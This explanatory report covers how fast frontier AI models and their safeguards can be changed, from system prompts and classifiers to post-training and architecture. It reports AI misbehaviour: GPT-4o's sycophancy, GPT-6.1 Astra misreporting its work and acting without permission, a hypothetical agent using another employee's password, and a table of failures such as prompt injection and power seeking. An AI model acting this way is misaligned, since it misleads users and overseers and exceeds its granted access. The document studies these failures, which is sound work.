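# How fast frontier AI models and their safeguards can be changed and redeployed

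## What can be changed in a deployed AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each consists mainly of weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine the strength of the connections in a large network. Most people use these models through a product in which a company has combined one or more of them with other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, treats GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and other parts.

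Companies keep changing AI systems after launch to fix faults, block newly discovered forms of misuse, cut costs and make the answers more useful. An "update" may be one sentence of instructions or the product of months of computation. How long it takes depends heavily on which layer of the system it changes, and also on what has to happen before and after the edit.

### Inside the model: architecture and weights

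The architecture is the design of the network. Most leading models are versions of the transformer, which is built around "attention", a mechanism that helps the network pick out the most relevant parts of its input. The architecture also determines how much of the network runs for each word. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion of them at a time, according to SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss-120b*. A set of weights fits one particular network design, so engineers who change the architecture usually have to produce new weights too.

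Those weights come first from pretraining, the initial training run in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A new pretraining run replaces every weight. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. A checkpoint that testers examine may differ from the version the public later receives.

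Post-training follows pretraining and is shorter. It adjusts the existing weights to shape how the model behaves, including what it refuses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process for GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a pretrained model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning: the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals may cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Developers can change the model's behaviour by adding a signal or adjusting the balance between signals, then training again. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Each involved new post-training and, going by this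 description, no new pretraining run.

### Around the model: the path of one request

The easiest way to see the remaining layers is to follow a single request. Suppose a biology student opens the Claude app and selects Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. She attaches a research article and asks how a certain virus enters human cells.

The service first checks whether a customer may use the model at all. Access rules can differ between two products that are otherwise nearly the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's page for developers, confirms that Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's safety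 classifiers. The company can grant or remove a customer's access by editing permissions, without changing the model's weights. It can also remove everyone's access at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when a US export-control order led it to suspend both models.

The app then combines the student's question, her article, any earlier conversation and the system prompt into the text that the model will process. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message, and the operator can change it by editing the text. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes one that starts every conversation in the Claude apps, where it provides current information and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic updates this prompt periodically, but the updates do not apply to the API, the programming interface through which other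 businesses build on Claude. The same model can therefore behave differently in the app and in a customer's product.

The next part that can be changed is the safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that Fable 5's classifiers run on every request and check everything the model reads, including files and search results. The student's article could therefore trigger a block even if her question did not. Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. With a wider margin, the classifiers miss fewer attacks but block more harmless requests from students.

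*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic design in which a classifier first assesses the prompt alone and then examines the answer in small batches as the main model produces it. To save computing power, a lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. In one version, about a tenth of traffic reached the second stage.

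Some classifiers are separate models, while others are probes, small programs that take the main model's internal activity as input. Probes add little computation because the main model produces that activity anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put probes against cyber misuse into versions of Gemini that the public uses. A probe is trained on the internal activity of one particular model, so further post-training of that model may force the developer to retrain the probe, or at least to check it again.

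The smallest possible change to a classifier is to move its threshold, the score above which it blocks. Retraining the classifier takes more work and changes its weights, but the main model's weights need not change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one revision in which staff rewrote the classifier's rules, collected comments from experts, prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and verified that it still caught dangerous content. This took "several weeks" and, in the company's own testing, cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

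If the request passes, it reaches the main model, which runs on chips controlled by serving software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this layer in unusual detail. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and a single model occupies tens of chips or more. The software calculates a probability for each possible next word, draws one, and repeats the process. Engineers can change this layer by editing code or settings without changing the weights, but the model's answers may still change. In August 2025, a faulty setting on Google's chips occasionally gave high probability to the wrong words, and some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Comparing weights is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has changed.

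The model may still decline to help because post-training has taught it to. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers that such a refusal arrives as ordinary text, while a block by a classifier carries a special code. The difference affects how quickly overcaution can be corrected, since fixing the model may require new post-training and fixing a classifier does not.

A classifier may well block the student's request, because Anthropic lists virology among the subjects that Fable 5 often blocks. The request then goes to a less capable fallback model. In autumn 2026 the fallback was Claude Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for requests about offensive hacking techniques. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. API customers have to turn fallback on themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that they can choose the substitute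 models or accept the company's recommendations, which Anthropic can change on its own servers without any action by the customer. Such a change alters a routing rule and, again, no weights.

### Where the model runs

Who can make these edits depends on where the copy of the model is hosted. A developer controls every layer on its own service and can, in principle, change any of them at will.

Many customers instead reach the model through a cloud platform that resells it, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. *Data protection*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that after a developer delivers a model to Bedrock, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts run by Amazon staff. The developer can't access those accounts, the logs or what customers type. A developer with a correction therefore has to hand it over and wait for the platform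 to install it. Cloud arrangements differ, and Anthropic itself manages some of the versions on Google's cloud. Resold copies can still lag, though. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, it released the new version first on its own apps and API, with the cloud platforms "to follow".

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot change those copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that after such a release the company can neither add protections nor revoke access, and that businesses may have to rebuild the safeguards that OpenAI supplies on its own service. The developer can publish a better version, but people don't have to delete the old one.

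### The five stages of a change

Editing a layer is only one part of changing it. Someone has to detect a problem, decide to act, build the change, check it and spread it to users. Where each stage waits for the one before, the total is a simple sum:

**total time = detecting + deciding + building + checking + spreading**

Suppose a team needs two days to recognise a fault, half a day to agree on a response, one hour to write the correction, a day to test it and a day and a half to deliver it everywhere. Users wait five days and one hour. A tool that wrote the correction instantly would shorten that wait by one hour. If the test fails, the team has to rework the correction and users wait longer.

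In real cases, checking, detection or spreading alone has taken more than a week. In April 2026 Anthropic added a two-sentence instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep most final answers to 100 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company tested the instruction for multiple weeks, saw no harm and released it on 16 April. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one measure, which the earlier testing had missed, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

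Another bug in the same tool took longer to find than to fix. On 26 March Anthropic released a change that kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning, which made the model seem forgetful. Users complained, but two unrelated experiments hid the symptoms from the company's engineers, who needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic released the fix on 10 April.

The last stage, spreading the change to users, can be just as slow. In this "rollout", developers move users to the new version, usually in stages, starting with a small "canary" group whose experience may reveal problems early. On 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for a different kind of work. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and completed the rollout on its own service and Google's platform by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September.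 Correcting the error on all three platforms took about six weeks from the first misdirected request, including about two weeks to roll out the fix.

A company can shorten the wait with a rollback, which moves users back to the old version. This removes most of the building stage because that version already exists. The company can also apply a quick change at one layer while it prepares a slower one at another, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it patched GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began a full rollback.

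All these dates come from the companies, and outsiders can seldom check them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how developers build, safeguard and deploy most of their advanced models. Published accounts also tend to follow failures that users had already noticed, so they may not represent the many changes that went smoothly.

The table below gives a rough time scale for changing each layer on a developer's own service, from the decision to act until a version is ready for rollout. It excludes the time needed to detect a problem and to roll out the new version. These time scales are claims that the following sections test.

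| Layer | What the developer edits | Do the main model's weights change? | Rough time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Permissions | No | Hours |
| Fallback | Routing rule | No | Hours to days |
| System prompt | Text | No | Hours to days; weeks with long testing |
| Safety classifiers | Threshold, or the classifier's rules, training data and weights | No | Days for a threshold; weeks for retraining |
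| Chips and serving software | Code and settings | No | Days to weeks |
| Post-training | Existing weights | Yes | Weeks |
| Pretrained weights | All weights, in a new training run | Yes | Months |
| Architecture | Design of the network, then usually all weights | Usually | Months or longer |

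## How long does it take to change a frontier model's architecture?

The time depends mostly on how many of the old weights the developer can keep. A new design usually requires a new pretraining run, which takes weeks or months. Engineers can sometimes alter one part of a finished model and train it a little further, which takes days or even hours. Changing only how the chips run the model often requires no training.

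Each route also involves experiments, programming and tests before and after the computing. Most of the public evidence comes from developers of open-weight models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their models' architectures.

### Pretraining a new design from scratch

A simple formula estimates how long a pretraining run takes:

**training time = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (number of chips × operations per second that each chip achieves)**

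Active parameters are the weights that the network uses for each token (a word or piece of a word). For every token, the network multiplies a number by each active weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight. The top of the fraction is therefore the total arithmetic, and the bottom is how much the whole cluster of chips completes in a second.

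DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, published enough about its 2024 model DeepSeek-V3 to check the formula. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and the company pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips. DeepSeek gave the missing speed, about 385 trillion operations per second per chip, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The calculation is then:

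- Total operations: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴
- Speed of the cluster: 2,048 × 385 trillion ≈ 7.88 × 10¹⁷ per second
- Time: about 4.17 million seconds, or 48 days

DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. The formula gives 2.37 million, about 11% too low. This is probably mainly because the formula counts only the arithmetic that involves weights, while DeepSeek's measured speed also includes comparing tokens with one another in attention.

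Estimating the length of a training run from the chips' rated speed would cause a much larger error. DeepSeek's chips ran at about 39% of their rated maximum, so anyone who assumed the maximum would have predicted a run of 19 days. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports only 21% for a smaller open model in pretraining.

The best-documented run since then is that of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. The main pretraining stage took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and restarts. Two shorter stages, on selected data and long documents, together took 2.5 days, and post-training took about nine. Olmo 3 is far smaller than a frontier model, and the team was using a recipe it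 had already settled on. The paper notes that substantial new research ideas could have made the timeline much longer.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a third run, which trained a 70-billion-parameter model at a Swiss supercomputing centre. The run used about 6 million chip-hours, which would take 61 days on 4,096 chips. That count omits failures, downtime and early performance problems. *Apertus* estimates that a realistic run would take about 90 days with overheads included, not counting the time engineers need to set up the system.

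The results in the table are the formula's total operations divided by the chip-hours for each model's main pretraining stage. All three teams used chips from the same NVIDIA generation, and the results are fairly close.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Implied operations per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.66 million | 343 trillion |
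| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 0.98 million | 300 trillion |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 6 million | 292 trillion |

Newer models take more computation to train. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula gives almost three times as many operations as for V3. If every chip ran at the same speed as in V3's training, V3's cluster would need about 142 days, and a cluster eight times as large would need 18. The length of a run therefore depends partly on how many chips the company assigns to it. The company also decides when the run starts, and Anthropic has delayed pretraining.

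### Converting an existing model

In 2025 DeepSeek changed the attention mechanism of an existing model without pretraining a new one. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. DeepSeek's replacement, sparse attention, adds a small component called a lightning indexer, which scores every earlier token for relevance using much less computation than the main attention. The main attention then processes only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is one in 64 at the end of a text of about 131,000 tokens.

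The score itself is a short sum. For the current token *t* and an earlier token *s*, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines it as:

**score(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) × max(0, qⱼ(t) · k(s))**

Here k(s) is a list of numbers that the indexer computes from the earlier token, and each qⱼ(t) is a list it computes from the current token. The dot product is large when the two lists match well, the "max" replaces negative dot products with zero, and the weights wⱼ determine how much each comparison counts.

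DeepSeek began with a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, an earlier model that could already handle texts of this length. It then converted the model in two stages:

1. **Warm-up.** Engineers added the indexer and froze all the other weights. The model kept using ordinary attention, and the indexer learned to predict which tokens that attention favoured. The training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This stage took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.
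2. **Sparse training.** Engineers switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained all the weights to work with it. The main model learned by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, while the indexer continued to learn from the main model's attention. This stage took 15,000 steps and 943.7 billion tokens.

The two stages used about 6% as many tokens as V3's pretraining. At V3's pretraining pace of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, they would take about 170,000 chip-hours, or 3.5 days on 2,048 chips. The actual conversion probably took longer, since attention takes more compute on such long texts.

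DeepSeek then had to post-train the converted model. It trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, used their answers to train a single model, and finished with reinforcement learning. The company says post-training took more than 10% as much computing as pretraining. If that refers to V3's pretraining, post-training took over 266,000 chip-hours, compared with 5,000 for V3's own post-training. It may therefore have used as much computing as the conversion.

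To check whether quality had suffered, DeepSeek compared V3.1-Terminus with V3.2-Exp, an experimental release with the new attention and the same post-training strategy. The two performed similarly on the company's benchmarks. They also had closely matched ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. DeepSeek reports a significant speed-up on long texts. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper from Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, reports that sparse attention cuts attention computation by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 on long sequences.

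Zhipu had adopted the same mechanism for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. After a warm-up of about 2.8 billion tokens, its engineers needed 20 billion tokens of sparse training, about a fiftieth of DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek-V3's cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day, so 20 billion would take it under two hours. Even if long texts made training several times slower, the conversion would still take only hours on a similar cluster.

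Zhipu's results with sparse attention are mixed, although the company describes the method as lossless. After conversion, the score rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on one test with long documents but fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on another. Zhipu also converted a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash. After only the warm-up, the model's score on the longest texts in RULER, a test of finding and combining facts, fell from 79.2 to 71.4. Training the whole model on another 150 billion tokens recovered nearly all of the loss.

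Other designs were harder to convert to. Using a 9-billion-parameter model, Zhipu's engineers tested several more efficient forms of attention and trained each version on 190 billion tokens. In one version, half of the layers, in a fixed alternating pattern, processed only a limited window of recent text. Its RULER score fell by 30 points at the greatest length. When the engineers instead searched for the layers where this restriction did the least harm, the loss shrank to 5.7 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a conversion will work just because a similar one did.

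Researchers continued to publish conversions in 2026:

- The developers in *SPLA* (2026) pretrained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with ordinary attention and then adapted it to a sparse design.
- In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), researchers tried both routes. A model with sparse attention from the start learned almost exactly as well as an ordinary one over 3 trillion tokens, and they also converted an ordinary checkpoint with a warm-up much like DeepSeek's.
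- Researchers adapted Qwen3-32B, an existing open-weight model, with 64 billion tokens in *MassAlloc Attention* (2026). By the formula, that is about 11 hours of work for Olmo 3's 1,024 chips at the speed they achieved.

Besides switching a model to sparse attention, engineers can replace its attention with a fixed-size memory. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) surveys the methods, which usually match the new layers to the old ones, train the new network to imitate the old one, continue pretraining, or combine these steps. Engineers can also turn an ordinary model into a "mixture of experts" by copying its layers into several experts and training further. Only some parts of the resulting network run for each token.

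The more a new architecture differs from the old one, the less the old weights help. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes copying the compatible part of the previous model's weights into a new network, but then training it on about 12 trillion tokens, nearly as many as DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek went back to full pretraining for V4, which changed the connections between layers as well as the attention. At a text length of one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's computation for each new token.

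### Changing only how the model runs

A company can make a finished model cheaper to run without changing its architecture. One common method is quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on fewer chips. DeepSeek notes in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that developers widely use quantization methods such as GPTQ and AWQ to save memory when they run models, but seldom use them during training.

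Rounding a trained model's weights to lower precision avoids a new training run but can reduce accuracy. For V4, DeepSeek added "quantization-aware training" during post-training, which trained the model to work with 4-bit numbers in parts of the network. Lowering precision can therefore involve changing only the serving software, or training as well.

Some ways to speed up serving depend on choices that the developer made much earlier. DeepSeek's V3 has an extra module that guesses the token after next, and the main model then checks the guess. The main model accepts 80% to 90% of these guesses, which lets V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek could switch this on when serving V3 because it had already trained the module with the rest of the network.

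### What takes time outside the training run

DeepSeek published its V3 report in December 2024 and its V4 report more than a year later, in 2026. V3's pretraining, by comparison, took less than two months. The company released other models between the two reports, so the gap doesn't measure how long V4 took to develop, but a new architecture requires much more than the final training run.

The work starts with experiments on small models. DeepSeek tests each new technique extensively at small scale, makes minimal adjustments at large scale and then combines the techniques in one full run. Before training V3 at lower precision, it tried the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The company's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for all of V3's training excludes this kind of research. Trials can use more data than the change itself. Zhipu's test on GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller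 model than GLM-5, used over seven times as many tokens as GLM-5's sparse training.

Experiments also reveal designs that fail when scaled up. V4 uses wider connections to carry information between layers. DeepSeek found that an earlier version of this idea often made training unstable in models with many layers, so it put a mathematical limit on how much the connections could amplify a signal. A company that discovered such a problem halfway through a full training run could lose weeks.

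Engineers then have to write code to run the new architecture. Chips run a network using kernels, small programs that each do one kind of calculation efficiently, and a new form of attention usually needs new kernels. DeepSeek says V4's design would have resulted in hundreds of separate small operations, and its engineers wrote combined kernels to replace most of them. They also had to extend the training software to handle the new attention, the new connections and a new method of updating the weights.

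Every additional type of chip adds to this work. DeepSeek used both NVIDIA and Huawei chips to test one of V4's main techniques for speeding up computation. Zhipu says it adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, from the kernels up to the serving software. The chip can also affect the architecture. Zhipu's engineers concluded that DeepSeek had chosen the number of attention heads in V3, which run comparisons in parallel, to suit the H800. They used a third fewer in their own design.

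New chips cause delays even when the architecture is familiar. Trinity Large, an open model from the company Arcee, was trained on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 chips when the chips were brand new. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that early test versions of PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI, did not fully support the chip, and that later ones ran more slowly on it. The developers also expected more frequent hardware failures at first.

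Then the serving software has to support the new design. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. V4's two forms of attention compress these results by different amounts, so DeepSeek built a new system to organise them and keep some on disk. A cloud platform or a business that runs its own copy of the model also needs compatible software, even if the developer has finished its version.

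Post-training comes next. It took Ettinger and colleagues nine days for a fairly small model, partly because they ran each stage several times with different settings. The training-time formula predicts this stage poorly because the chips spend much of their time generating text, waiting for one another and running evaluations. In the *EngGPT2* project, the chips ran at well below 10% of their rated speed during post-training.

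A converted model also needs new safety tests, and the developer has to recheck any probes it uses, since the conversion can change every weight. DeepSeek's comparison of V3.2-Exp with its predecessor covered capability benchmarks, user preferences and long documents, none of which shows whether the new model still refuses the same harmful requests.

### Why developers reuse a base model

Developers therefore have a strong reason to build several releases on one base model, the network that comes out of pretraining. Base training took about 47 of the 56 days in Olmo 3's timeline, so a second release from the same base could skip more than four-fifths of that time. The Allen Institute used its 32-billion-parameter base to make separate models for step-by-step reasoning and for short, direct answers, and later trained the reasoning model for longer to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. OpenAI updated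 GPT-4o repeatedly through post-training, and the base model of its GPT-6.1 Astra is a more recent case of reuse. A developer that keeps the architecture can also keep most of its kernels and serving software.

Reusing a base model became more attractive as later stages of training began to produce larger gains. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, described companies turning to "reasoning" methods as the returns from larger pretraining runs seemed to diminish. Pretraining has still kept growing, at least among open-weight developers. Caputo put the data for leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, while Zhipu used 28.5 trillion for GLM-5's base model and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4. Developers now seem to invest heavily in both pretraining and later training, and to spread the cost of each base model over several releases.

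### How far the evidence applies to closed laboratories

The training-time formula should also apply to closed models if their networks are broadly similar, but outsiders rarely know the number of active parameters, the amount of data or the number of chips. Closed companies also have far larger clusters. At V3's speed per chip, 100,000 chips could repeat its pretraining in about a day. Yet according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading developers' runs still take weeks or months, so they probably use the additional chips to train larger models on more data.

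The evidence on conversion is harder to apply to closed models. V3.2 and GLM-5 show that a developer can change the attention of a very large model with a small fraction of its original training. These models are reasonably close to the frontier, and DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. But a closed company's model may be harder to convert, or the company may have better tools for converting it. Porting may also take longer. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on chips from three manufacturers and might need new kernels for each.

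Published reports probably also favour projects that went well. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during V3's training. A company whose run failed would have less reason to publish a detailed account. For closed models, outsiders may not know that the architecture has changed. If a company cuts its price or accepts longer documents, it may have pretrained a new model, converted an old one or improved its serving software.

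## How long does it take to retrain a model's safety behaviour?

Retraining a model's safety behaviour took at least 38 days in the case with the clearest dates. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it was working on better answers for ChatGPT users in mental distress, and released the retrained model in October.

The computing alone can take much less time. DeepSeek-V3's post-training would take under two and a half hours on the 2,048 chips used to pretrain it, and V3.2's would probably take over five days on the same chips. But developers also have to decide how the model should behave, collect examples, build tests and check the result, and may have to train again if it disappoints.

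### The steps of a post-training update

In its account of the GPT-4o updates, OpenAI says post-training starts with example answers and continues with reinforcement learning. A company that wants to give better answers to users with delusions therefore needs examples of good answers, and may need clinicians to write them.

During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer. Developers give every signal a weight, and training pushes the model towards answers with a high combined score.

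One update usually contains many small changes to this process, such as a new reward signal or more recent data. OpenAI tests these changes separately and then combines them into one candidate model. Separate tests make it easier to see what each change does, but they can't show how the changes interact, so OpenAI also has to evaluate the combined model.

That evaluation includes automated tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, experts' conversations with the model, and safety tests that look for harmful answers. For models that may be more capable than earlier ones, OpenAI also checks whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the candidate still looks good, a small number of users try it, and the company compares their reactions with those of people using the old version.

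The developer then has to decide whether to launch, and the test results may conflict. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which flattered users and validated their doubts. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the test scores and early users' reactions were positive.

### How one reward signal can weaken another

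Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The developer's main reward signal, which measures quality and has a weight of 3, scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5.

Two teams now propose new signals, each with a weight of 1. One predicts whether the user will click "thumbs up", and the other measures how well the answer suits the user's known tastes. Both give the candid answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. With these invented numbers, the combined scores are:

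| Signals in use | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | Candid |
| Quality and thumbs-up | 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7 | 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 | Candid |
| Quality and tastes | 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7 | 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 | Candid |
| All three | 2.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 3.0 | 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.3 | Flattering |

Each new signal looks safe when its team tests it alone, because the candid answer still scores highest. The problem appears only after the developer merges the signals, which reduces the quality signal's share of the total weight from 100% to 60% even though nobody has edited it. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the GPT-4o update, saying that changes that had each looked beneficial together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

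The developer could raise the weight on quality to 5, and the candid answer would again score higher, 4.6 to 4.3. But this would reduce the influence of the new signals on every other kind of question, including those where they were meant to improve the answers. The developer would then have to retrain the model and repeat the tests.

### The 2025 update for users in distress

On 4 August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. On 26 August, in *Helping people when they need it most*, it said it was working on an update to GPT-5, by then the default model in ChatGPT. The update would teach the model to calm such conversations by grounding the person in reality. OpenAI released it on 3 October, 60 days after acknowledging the problem and 38 days after announcing the update.

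The work had started before either date. By 4 August more than 90 physicians had helped OpenAI write scoring guides for long conversations. While the retraining continued, the company also prepared a faster measure, sending some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. It announced on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that this routing would start soon. In late September ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, said that tests had begun (quoted in Willison, 2025).

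OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company made the update. Staff mapped the possible harms, measured how often they occurred, asked outside experts to review the definitions, post-trained the model, and measured again. More than 170 clinicians took part over several months, some writing ideal responses and others rating different models' answers.

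OpenAI reports large improvements in all three areas that it measured:

| Area | Fall in undesired answers in ChatGPT traffic | Score on automated tests, before and after | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

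The automated scores come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The figures for real traffic are uncertain because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates, for example, that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It attributes the fall in the suicide and self-harm figure to additional safeguards as well as to the new model.

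The clinicians found smaller gains than the automated tests did. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% with the August version of GPT-5 to 8% with the new model, a drop of 89%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and found a drop of only 39%. Their comparison should have shown the larger drop, because OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The clinicians may have rated different conversations, or the automated graders may have overrated a model that OpenAI had trained to follow the same guidelines. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases.

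Some other scores got slightly worse after the update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the versions of 15 August and 3 October on 13 categories of disallowed content. Twelve scores improved, and the one for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. The drop on extremism may be noise, but the rise in false answers is probably real, given the number of questions. OpenAI doesn't say whether the training on distress caused that rise or whether the update included other changes.

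### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A retrained model can also fail its checks and never reach users. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra.

Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. According to passages the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the newspaper, the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

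GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on earlier models in another respect, as it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain calls this "avoiding laziness" and describes a trade-off between it and "staying within scope".

The conflict is clear in an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Suppose an agent has to update a customer database but its account lacks permission. If training rewards only finished tasks, an agent that uses another employee's password scores higher than one that stops to ask. But if training punishes every unapproved step, the agent may stop to ask about trivial ones. OpenAI has not published the test scores or the reward signals for GPT-6.1 Astra. Without the reward signals, outsiders can't tell whether a new signal or a changed weight caused the regression.

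OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The *Wall Street Journal* adds that the company hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model. That would discard this round of post-training but keep the pretraining. OpenAI gave no date for a replacement, so the case doesn't show how long such a repair takes.

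The decision suggests that OpenAI's launch rules have changed since the GPT-4o update. After that update, the company promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good. It found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public launch, so it did not need to roll the model back. Chief executive Sam Altman described the decision on television as a normal part of business.

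### Using AI models to find the fix

In August 2026 researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Anthropic and UC Berkeley reported an attempt to automate part of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the task of correcting ten alignment failures, which are ways in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers or users want:

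| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Contradicts its own belief when someone puts pressure on it |
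| Hallucination | Adds claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their demographic group |
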